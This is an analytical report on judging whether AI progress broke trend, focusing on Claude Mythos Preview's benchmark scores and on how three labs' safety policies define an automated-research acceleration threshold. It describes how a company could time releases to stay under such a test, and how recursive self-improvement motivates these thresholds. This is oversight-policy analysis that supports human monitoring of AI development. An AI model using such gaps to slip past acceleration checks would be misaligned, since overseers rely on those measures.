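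Release scores can't show whether a lab improved steadily between releases or all at once. A lab that gains 14 points overnight once a year and releases the result immediately has the same public record as one that gains 14 points gradually over each year and releases annually. Scores for internal models or partly trained versions could show the difference, but labs rarely publish them. Combining scores from several labs helps somewhat, because their large advances are unlikely to arrive on the same day. But if they all adopt a new method within months, the best score across labs can still have a real step.

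A step can also be sudden for users and still be on trend. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's. Someone who went straight from GPT-3 to GPT-4 got that whole improvement at once, even though a forecaster could have predicted roughly that gain from the earlier trend.

Reasoning models provide good evidence of a step that the release schedule can't explain. OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, 84 days after Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the previous record. At 6 points a year, the pace of non-reasoning models, the record would have risen by 1.4 points in that time, but it rose by 6.6.

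The gain from DeepSeek's V3 to R1 was also 6.6 points, and it is a better test because the two models share a base model. Even at the faster pace of 14 points a year, the 25 days between their releases account for only 1 point, so most of the gain must have come from the added reasoning training.

### Three patterns in later releases

When a model scores well above the trend line, later releases can continue at the old pace on a higher line (a level shift), improve at a new pace (a slope change), or return to the old line. If they return to the old line, the early model was ahead of the trend or had a lucky score, and later releases eventually reach the same score.

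An invented example shows how long it takes to tell the three patterns apart. The old trend line rises by one point a month, and a model released in month 12 scores 6 points above it. Labs then release a model every four months. In the last column, the pace doubles.

| Month | Old line | Return to the old line | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 112 | 118 | 118 | 118 |
| 16 | 116 | 116 | 122 | 126 |
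| 20 | 120 | 120 | 126 | 134 |
| 24 | 124 | 124 | 130 | 142 |

The three patterns are identical in month 12. If progress returns to the old line, the model released in month 16 doesn't set a record, so a chart of the frontier stays flat for eight months. Someone looking only at record-holders could mistake this for stagnation.

A level shift and a slope change are harder to tell apart, because both put the next model above the old line. They become distinguishable only as the gap between them grows. On the ECI, Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record-holder reaches about 5 points above the line. If the pace doubled from 14 points a year to 28, it would take about four months before a typical new record-holder scored above that range. If the pace rose by 40%, it would take almost 11 months. Several models together can settle the question sooner, since they are unlikely to all score high by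 chance.

### Reasoning models as a level shift and a slope change

Reasoning models brought both a jump in capability and faster progress afterwards. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the trend line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace, and then rises more than twice as fast. The April report found a similar jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast, in the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks.

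The report's fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. This benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests labs haven't trained their models for such tight limits. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and labs can train models on the results. Progress may not have sped up as much on other kinds of work.

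Even the estimated date of the change depends on whether the trend line can jump. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the ECI's acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and that of time horizons to October. A line that can bend but not jump has to steepen early to reach the higher scores that follow. The reasoning and non-reasoning lines, extended backwards, meet in about February 2024, so we would expect a jump in September to produce a bend between those two months. The April date therefore doesn't show that progress sped up before reasoning models arrived.

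The cause is less certain than the timing. Epoch AI notes that labs also began using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning at about the same time. On individual measures, some smoothly accelerating curves predicted later scores nearly as well as two separate lines did, so the change may have been partly gradual.

A faster growth rate can also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that growth in time horizons had sped up from about threefold a year before 2024 to tenfold. It attributed the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of labs' computing budgets. Labs can multiply their spending on it quickly while that share is small, but after that it can grow only about as fast as their total spending. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling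 every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, so there was no sign of the slowdown by then.

If the faster pace ends, it will look like a very large level shift. Two years at 14 points a year instead of 6 would leave the line 16 points above the old trend, even if progress then returned to 6 points a year.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives newer evidence of a possible slope change. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help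 from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders will have to rely largely on the scores of Anthropic's next models.

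## Claude Mythos Preview judged against each baseline

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Some analysts soon found more than eight months of progress in those two months, while others thought the model was about on trend. Gary Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, called it only incrementally better than other recent models. Few people outside Anthropic could run it, so most analysts relied on Anthropic's published scores. They disagreed mainly because they compared those scores with different earlier models.

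### Against earlier Claude models

Anthropic's slope ratio for Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. An analysis on the forum LessWrong gives the slopes behind the two ends of that range, in AECI points a year:

| Breakpoint | Earlier pace | Later pace | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier pace is almost the same in both rows. The later pace is much higher in the second row because that line covers only Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which came out 61 days apart.

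The LessWrong analysis multiplied two months by 4.28 and got 8.6 months of progress. But at 67.4 points a year, Claude would have gained about 11 points in 61 days, and the analyst read a gain of only about 8 from Anthropic's chart. The analyst noticed the mismatch and suspected a misreading. Anthropic may also have used an earlier date for Mythos Preview, since gaining 8 points at that rate takes only 43 days. At the slower earlier pace, 8 points is six months of progress, which is the safer estimate because it comes directly from the scores.

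The scores contained a scaling error. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic accidentally gave the reference score of 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original, and corrected this when it released Opus 4.7. On the corrected chart, the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is about 7 points instead of 8, and the earlier pace is 13.6 points a year instead of 15.7. Both fell by about 13%, so the gain still equals about six months of progress at the earlier pace.

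Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of trend. It made six months of progress over Opus 4.6 in two months. Two months of that progress would have been expected on trend, which leaves about four, and Opus 4.6 was already about a month above the line. This agrees with Anthropic's figure of 5.8 points above the earlier line, which is 5.1 months at 13.6 points a year.

Mythos Preview's lead over an earlier model on a single test can depend on how Anthropic ran the earlier model. In one test, models have to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. Anthropic reports a 399-fold speed-up for Mythos Preview, about twice the 190-fold speed-up for Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold, slightly more than Mythos Preview, with an experimental scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps.

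### Against models from every lab

According to Mowshowitz's summary, Ramez Naam converted the AECI scores to the public scale and found that they showed Claude catching up with OpenAI rather than the field accelerating. Ryan Greenblatt disputed that the comparison was meaningful.

There are three reasons to be cautious about the conversion. The LessWrong analyst noticed that Naam's chart had the wrong public score for Claude 3 Opus. Benjamin Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the converted score of about 161 is probably slightly too high because of Anthropic's scaling error. A conversion also can't remove bias in the original data, so if Anthropic had tuned its models to its private benchmarks, the converted score would be too high.

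*How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from May 2026, provides a check that doesn't depend on the AECI. It runs the ordinary benchmark results that Anthropic published for Mythos Preview through Epoch AI's public code and gets a score of 160.4. Replacing one flawed programming benchmark and adding several that Epoch AI leaves out raises the score to 161.5. The post also converts the AECI score directly and gets 161.

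| Estimate | Score | Months ahead of the cross-lab trend | Months ahead of Claude's own line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's benchmarks | 160.4 | 1 (−1 to 3.7) | 4.0 |
| Converted AECI | 161 | 1.6 (−1 to 4) | 4.5 |
| Adjusted benchmarks | 161.5 | 2 (0.3 to 4.5) | 4.9 |

The third column and its uncertainty ranges come from the post. For the last column, we fit a line to Epoch AI's public scores for eight Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Opus 4.6, each of which was Anthropic's best at the time. The line rises 14.3 points a year and reaches 155.6 on 7 April.

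Measured against earlier Claude models, Mythos Preview therefore gets nearly the same result on Epoch AI's public index as on Anthropic's private one. Todd treats the disagreement as a question of which index to trust. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model completes many steps by itself, while Epoch AI's depends more on hard mathematics. That may explain some of the difference, but the choice of earlier models explains most of it. Mythos Preview's lead is about three months smaller when the same score is compared with the cross-lab trend instead of the Claude trend.

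The period matters too. Claude had been improving unusually quickly on the public index since August 2025:

| Claude model | Date | Score | OpenAI's best by then | Cross-lab line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 144.4 | 147.5 | 150.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 146.9 | 150.0 | 152.2 |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 154.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 156.2 | 157.2 |
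| Mythos Preview (estimates) | April 2026 | 160.4 to 161.5 | 158.6 | 159.5 |

The last column extends Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models to each date. Opus 4.1 was more than 5 points below it, and Opus 4.6 was about 2 points below. About half of the catching up had therefore happened before Mythos Preview. Naam's description of Claude as well below OpenAI's models fits Opus 4.1 better than Opus 4.5, which was almost level with OpenAI's best. (These are September 2026 scores, and the figures available to Naam in April may have been different.)

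A line through only the four Claude models from August 2025 to February 2026 rises about 21 points a year. Mythos Preview is between one and two months ahead of that line, about the same as its lead over the cross-lab trend. Its lead is four or five months only if the line also includes Claude models from before August 2025, when progress was slower. But four models over six months are a weak basis for a trend, so the longer line is probably the better guide.

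In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt also wrote that Mythos Preview appeared to be much better than the best public models. The estimates above put it 2 or 3 points ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, the highest-scoring public model at the time. But GPT-5.4 Pro was a month old and the trend line had already risen a point above its score, so Mythos Preview could be clearly better than any public model and still be only slightly ahead of trend.

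Mythos Preview's score can also be estimated from the later Claude Fable 5, the public form of Mythos 5. Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview on the AECI, and Epoch AI gave Fable 5 a score of 162.5. If a point is worth about the same on both scales, Mythos Preview would have scored about 160 on Epoch's scale, roughly half a month ahead of the cross-lab trend. This estimate is rough because Fable 5's extra safeguards may have affected its score, but it supports the lower estimates.

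### The argument for comparing Claude with Claude

Mowshowitz preferred Anthropic's own trend line as the baseline because a good score despite Claude's usual weaknesses on the ECI should raise expectations for the next Claude models. This argument concerns forecasting Anthropic's models, so it is compatible with Naam's conclusion that the field as a whole hadn't accelerated.

He expected Mythos Preview to benefit both from being larger than Opus and from two more months of research. After allowing for these, he no longer saw a break in trend. But he considered Anthropic's new ability to make good use of a larger model to be effectively a break in itself.

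Whether the training run was unusually large also depends on the baseline. Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ calculations to train Mythos Preview, which the LessWrong analysis says roughly matches Epoch AI's long-run trend in training compute. The run could still have been unusually large for Anthropic. Todd notes that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it is about five times as large. He thinks the two most plausible explanations for the jump are an unusually large increase in training compute and chance. Anthropic couldn't keep increasing its compute at such a rate, so if compute explains the jump, we should expect a level shift.

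### Single benchmarks

Mythos Preview's lead also varies widely between benchmarks. *How good is Mythos?* finds the model ten months ahead of trend on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, but only three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, which uses different problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, it was a little over one month ahead. On OSWorld, which tests how well a model operates a computer, it was on trend.

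The ten-month figure comes largely from a weak baseline. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had barely changed for almost a year, so the trend line was nearly flat and each extra point counted as many months of progress. OpenAI had also found flaws in at least 16% of the problems, including some that reject correct answers. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score at most about 84%, but Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. The post suggests that the model may have memorised some solutions. Anthropic looked for memorisation and concluded that it wasn't the main reason for the improvement.

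### The cyber index and the two versions

The best evidence that Mythos Preview was far ahead of the whole field comes from cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, using a modified form of the ECI method and scores from several labs. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days later, when the trend line was slightly higher, so the two scores are about three and a half months of progress apart.

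A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had reached almost the opposite conclusion. Its combined estimate put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead on cyber tests, compared with 1.4 months for GPT-5.5. Even its optimistic (90th percentile) estimate for Mythos Preview was only 2.6 months.

Much of the disagreement arose because testers used two versions of the model. Some outside testers had used an early version, saved partway through training, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. The version that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April was much stronger. On Cooling Tower, a simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute built for models to attack, the early version never completed the attack, while the April version did so in 3 of 10 attempts. No other model had succeeded. Epoch AI could not include this result in the index because the institute hadn't published the average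 number of steps completed, so the index may understate the April version's lead.

The choice of benchmarks also mattered. On CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI suspects that both were close to the highest score the test allows, which would hide a real difference between them. By June, Epoch AI could also use ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two newer tests on which models still had plenty of room to improve. These two tests, the institute's simulated networks and an Anthropic benchmark of financial programs account for much of the jump, so the 7-month estimate depends heavily on a few tests.

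Pass-or-fail results can make steady progress look sudden. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's other simulated attack, but Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Scott Alexander's invented example of an AI whose IQ starts at 100 and rises by one point a year. On a test of tasks that require an IQ of 120, it scores zero for twenty years and then suddenly passes everything. Mowshowitz accepts this but replies that some real tasks have such thresholds, so a smooth rise in ability can still have sudden effects.

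The index mostly measures how well a model exploits known flaws, rather than how well it finds new ones. Epoch AI found no benchmark for finding flaws that was still hard enough to be useful, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 organisations had reported. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models to find flaws, and earlier models might have found many of them with similar spending. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools.

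### Changing the date

The estimates so far date Mythos Preview to its announcement on 7 April. But according to Anthropic's system card, the company made an early version available for internal use on 24 February, after spending 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems.

Mythos Preview became available internally 19 days after Opus 4.6 was released. If we date Mythos Preview by internal availability but Opus 4.6 by release, the 7-point gain took 19 days instead of 61 days. The apparent pace then rises from 42 points a year to 134, or from three times the old pace to ten times.

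The extra speed comes entirely from mixing two kinds of date. Anthropic's staff presumably had Opus 4.6 before its release too. If we knew how long before, we could compare the two internal dates:

| Opus 4.6's internal lead over its release | Days between internal dates | Pace relative to the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 9.9 times |
| 2 weeks | 33 | 5.7 times |
| 4 weeks | 47 | 4.0 times |
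| 6 weeks | 61 | 3.1 times |

The gap between Mythos Preview's internal and public dates was exactly six weeks. If the gap had been the same for Opus 4.6, using the internal dates would give the same result as using the public ones.

The score and the February date also belong to different versions of the model. Anthropic's system card gives results for the final version unless Anthropic notes otherwise, but its staff received an early version on 24 February. Anthropic then kept training the model, and the cyber tests show that an early version could be much weaker than the final one. We would need a score for the February version to know how much of the 7-point gain already existed then.

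*How good is Mythos?* raises the opposite objection. It dates other models by general availability, but Mythos Preview was available only to selected partners. Ordinary customers first got a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. The table shows what happens if we move Mythos Preview's date and leave both trend lines alone, using the AECI for Claude's own line and the converted score of 161 for the cross-lab trend:

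| Date given to Mythos Preview | Months ahead of Claude's own line | Months from the cross-lab trend |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February, first internal use | 6.5 | 3.0 ahead |
| 7 April, announcement | 5.1 | 1.6 ahead |
| 9 June, release of Fable 5 | 3.0 | 0.5 behind |

The June date is too harsh as a measure of Anthropic's research, because the company had a better model to release by then. The February date is too generous unless the analyst also dates the earlier models from when their own labs first used them. Whichever date we choose, Mythos Preview stays at least three months ahead of the earlier Claude models, but its lead over the field could disappear.

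### The Claude models that followed

Opus 4.7 was close to the old trend line on the AECI, and the public scores show the same. The first column of figures below uses the line through the eight earlier Claude models, and the second uses Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models.

| Model | Public score | Months from Claude's own line | Months from the cross-lab trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (April) | 155.9 | on the line | 3.4 behind |
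| Opus 4.8 (May) | 157.7 | 0.1 ahead | 3.3 behind |
| Fable 5 (June) | 162.5 | 3.7 ahead | 0.4 ahead |
| Opus 5 (July) | 161.6 | 1.5 ahead | 1.9 behind |

Opus 4.7 and 4.8 followed the old Claude trend almost exactly, so the jump did not reach the smaller Opus models until Opus 5. Mowshowitz's advice to expect more from Claude worked well for Fable 5, but anyone who had applied it to Opus 4.7 and 4.8 would have expected too much.

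Fable 5 scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released 47 days earlier. The trend line for reasoning models rises by 1.8 points in that time, and the two models' 90% intervals overlap almost completely. Anthropic had taken the lead, but by too small a margin to show that progress across the field had sped up.

Anthropic's later models did not rise further above its old AECI trend line. Mythos 5 was about 5.9 points above the extended line in June, almost the same as Mythos Preview in April, and Mythos 5.1 was about 4.7 points above it in September, assuming a mid-month release. These gaps are approximate because Anthropic refitted the index between models, but they support Anthropic's conclusion that the jump was a one-time upward shift.

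METR's October estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled may not reflect a lasting speedup. The low end of its range was almost no change, and a jump during the period measured can raise such an estimate even if progress was equally fast before and after the jump.

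## How AI safety policies define a break in trend

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that treats a large enough acceleration in AI progress as a danger sign. If AI takes over much of AI research, new models could arrive faster than people can understand them or build defences against their misuse. The choice of baseline helps determine when these companies begin extra precautions.

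Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans at that point to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, and use AI to check the logs for threats. It also plans to publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

Anthropic promises to delay its models only in narrower circumstances. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if every competitor that has or will soon have a comparable model can already make that argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. So although the precautions are triggered by a comparison with past progress, whether Anthropic has to slow down depends on how it compares with other labs. If Anthropic doubled its pace and a less careful rival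 kept up, neither promise would apply.

### The three companies' thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) compared the three companies' wording, quoting OpenAI's policy from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025. Anthropic's entries below come from its 8 July revision, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
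|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up needed | 2 times | 5 times | "substantially" faster |
| Compared with | expected rate without much help from AI, and fastest extended rate seen without it | equivalent progress in 2024 | "historical rates" |
| How long | not fixed; defined as two years' progress in one | several months | not stated |
| What improves | AI's overall capabilities | a model generation, such as o1 to o3 | AI progress |
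| Whose models | not stated | OpenAI's, in its example | not stated |
| Which dates | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Cause | plausibly automated research | the model itself | use of the model in AI development |

None of the three thresholds specifies a benchmark. If a threshold doesn't specify whose models count, that choice can also change the verdict. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's speed-up fell from about 2 times to 1.4 times when METR included other labs' models. Anthropic would also meet its threshold, regardless of any trend, if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

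OpenAI gives the most specific example, a step like the one from o1 to o3 in just four weeks. Four weeks is meant to be a fifth of the original time, which implies that the original step took about 20 weeks. The full releases were 19 weeks apart, but much of that time was in 2025, and OpenAI's reference year is 2024. OpenAI first showed both models in 2024, but only 14 weeks apart, and a fifth of that is less than three weeks. OpenAI may have had internal dates in mind.

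On either count, OpenAI's threshold is very high. If an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 came every four weeks, the time horizon would double about every three and a half weeks, compared with every 3.6 months at the latest rate across labs.

Google DeepMind's wording leaves the most to judgement. Analysts could disagree about whether a 50% increase is substantial or only a tripling would be, and about when the historical period begins.

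### How Anthropic changed its reference rate

In February 2026, Anthropic defined its threshold as compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Some readers weren't sure whether this meant faster progress or more productive researchers, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant faster progress. The two differ because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. For example, if more computing power and better algorithms each normally bring a threefold gain in a year, together they bring a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean two ninefold gains in one year, or about 81-fold.

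The April wording also replaced the fixed years with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. This made it possible to meet the numerical test without any acceleration. Suppose capability rose by 20 points a year before AI helped with research and still does, but other sources of progress have weakened, so it would now rise by only 10 without AI. Progress is then double the expected rate, even though it hasn't sped up.

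In July, Anthropic added the condition that progress must also be double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions. In the example, progress would now have to reach 40 points a year. Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same even faster. If progress is only steady, a slowdown from other causes could keep offsetting AI's help.

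The extra condition can only make the threshold harder to meet, and how much harder depends on how much AI contributed to recent progress. On the ECI, the cross-lab frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards. If AI contributed little to the faster progress, double the rate means 31 points a year. If AI contributed significantly, only the earlier period can set the reference, and double the rate means 16.6 points a year, barely more than the pace since April 2024.

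Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that in August Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025. But the company also believed that its AI models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

### A shared test for all three companies

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that all three companies could adopt. A company would cross it when a model causes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. An analyst would check this in three steps:

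1. **Measure capability.** Anterola and colleagues prefer the ECI, because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models improve. They considered METR's time horizon but thought it was running out of hard enough tasks by May 2026.
2. **Find the normal rate.** The analyst fits a line to one company's scores over a fixed period, either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone. A line through the best models from all companies is an alternative.
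3. **Compare the company's newest frontier model with its previous one.** A frontier model here is one that scores higher than everything the company released before it.

The test is:

speed-up = (new score − earlier score) ÷ (years between releases × normal rate)

The company crosses the threshold if the speed-up is at least 5 and the two releases are at least three months apart. If it releases frontier models more often, the analyst compares the new model with the most recent one that is at least three months older. At five times the normal rate, a company makes 15 months of normal progress in three months.

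The factor of five comes from OpenAI's threshold, and three months is how Anterola and colleagues interpret "several months". With that interpretation, OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds require the same amount of progress above the trend:

extra progress = (speed-up − 1) × normal rate × years

Twice the normal rate for a year gives one extra year of progress. So does five times the normal rate for three months, since 4 × ¼ = 1. (This assumes that both companies use the same normal rate. If "several months" meant six, OpenAI's threshold would require two extra years.)

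But the two thresholds don't catch the same companies. A company that kept progressing at four times the normal rate would gain three extra years of progress every year but never reach a factor of five. Anterola and colleagues intend their test as a minimum, and any company can adopt a stricter one. A test of the extra progress itself would catch this company within four months, when it had gained one extra year. That test would need a time limit, because a company only 10% faster than normal would also gain an extra year over ten years.

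### Fixed and rolling reference periods

Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed reference period because a rolling one could hide a gradual acceleration. Suppose a company's progress speeds up by half every year:

| Year | Points gained | Speed-up over year 1 | Speed-up over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | n/a |
| 2 | 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
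| 5 | 50.6 | 5.1 | 1.5 |

Progress is more than twice as fast by year 3 as it was in year 1, and more than five times as fast by year 5. Its speed never reaches twice the previous year's, because that baseline also rises every year.

Comparing against a fixed period counts every later speed-up, including ones like the arrival of reasoning models that may have had little to do with automated research. The result also depends on which years are chosen. Anterola and colleagues expect 2024 alone to give a somewhat higher normal rate than 2018 to 2024 if progress had already sped up, but a single year gives a less precise estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline when it estimated that the pace had doubled. That period already includes the first year of reasoning models, so an earlier one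 would probably have given a larger speed-up.

Anthropic's July wording is a compromise that lets the reference rate rise over time, but only because of progress made without much help from AI. An acceleration that AI causes therefore shouldn't raise the standard. The drawback is that Anthropic has to judge how much AI contributed to progress before it can calculate the reference rate.

### Applying the shared test to Claude Mythos Preview

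Anterola and colleagues tried their test on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores they read from Anthropic's AECI chart. They put Mythos Preview at 161, Claude Opus 4.6 at 152 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 145. Opus 4.6 was only 61 days old, less than the three-month minimum, so they went back to Opus 4.5, which was 134 days old:

(161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 = 43.58 points a year

They set the normal rate at 16.36 points a year, based on the 16 points Anthropic gained in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This gives Mythos Preview a speed-up of 2.66. If we ignore the minimum and compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, the pace is 53.85 points a year and the speed-up is 3.29.

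Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach a factor of five. Its extra progress was also below the one-year mark. Anthropic would normally have gained 6 points in 134 days, and the other 10 points that Mythos Preview gained equal about seven more months of progress at that rate.

Both speed-ups are above Anthropic's factor of two, but its threshold also depends on the cause. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold, because the company attributed the gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Anthropic also defines the doubling in terms of a full year's progress, and this gain covers only four months.

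The calculation is rough. It takes the normal rate from two models instead of a fitted line, and reading Mythos Preview's score one point lower would reduce the speed-ups to 2.50 and 2.93. Anterola and colleagues recommend the public ECI but used Anthropic's private version here. On the public index, the estimates for Mythos Preview give a pace of 28 to 31 points a year since Opus 4.5. Claude's trend line on that index rises by 14.3 points a year, so the speed-up is only 2.0 to 2.2. None of these choices brings the speed-up close to five, but they affect how clearly it exceeds two.

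### How a company could time its releases

A company could lower its measured speed-up by delaying a release. Suppose its normal rate is one point a month, and it has a model 20 points better than the one it released four months ago. Releasing the new model now gives a speed-up of 5, but waiting another month reduces it to 4.

However, the delay would make the next model look faster. If that model is another 20 points better and comes out on its original date, three months after the delayed one, its speed-up is 6.7. To stay below five, the company would have to delay each model longer than the one before.

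Releasing a model slightly early can also work, because of the three-month minimum. Suppose the same company released a model in month 0 and one 6 points better in month 6, and its next model is another 15 points better. If the company releases it in month 9, the speed-up is exactly 5. If the company releases it a week earlier, the gap is less than three months, so the analyst has to compare it with the model from month 0 instead. The gain is 21 points in almost nine months, a speed-up of only 2.4.

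Analysts could prevent this by drawing a straight line between the two earlier models' scores to estimate the company's score exactly three months before the new release. The speed-up would then be about 5.1.

Anterola and colleagues would prefer to date a model by when staff could first use it or when its training finished, but they use release dates because companies don't always publish the others. They recognise that a company could delay a release to avoid crossing the threshold, and suggest that outside audits may be needed. Dating models by when staff could first use them would remove the benefit of such a delay.

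The date of Mythos Preview's first internal use, 24 February, is public. Using it instead of the release date, 7 April, shortens the gap since Opus 4.5 to 92 days and raises the speed-up to 3.9. This compares Mythos Preview's internal date with Opus 4.5's release date, so an auditor would need the internal dates of both models. The auditor would also need scores for models that the company never releases, such as Anthropic's Model 2, because the proposed test would otherwise miss them.

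Anthropic's policy guarantees a full outside review only when a risk report covers models that have crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so the guarantee doesn't help outsiders who suspect that the company has missed an acceleration. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request a review at other times. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's evidence, though Anthropic redacted much of it to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.

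### Measured and expected acceleration

The shared test can detect an acceleration only after it has happened. A new model's score reflects research the company did before it had that model to help. If the model speeds up research, the effect will appear in the scores of later models. Anterola and colleagues see this delay as a reason for companies to accept the test, since a company that has already measured a fivefold speed-up can expect even faster progress. But the delay also means that precautions would start late.

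Anthropic's threshold allows for this by counting a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small for any of these measures to detect.

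Anthropic changed its position in November, in documents for its planned public share offering. Zinner found that on 2 November the company added an admission that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, even under the stricter July wording, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the company's research is heading.

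Relying on forecasts lets a company act sooner, but it makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't publish. Anyone could repeat the shared test's calculation from public scores and release dates, but only after the faster models had come out.
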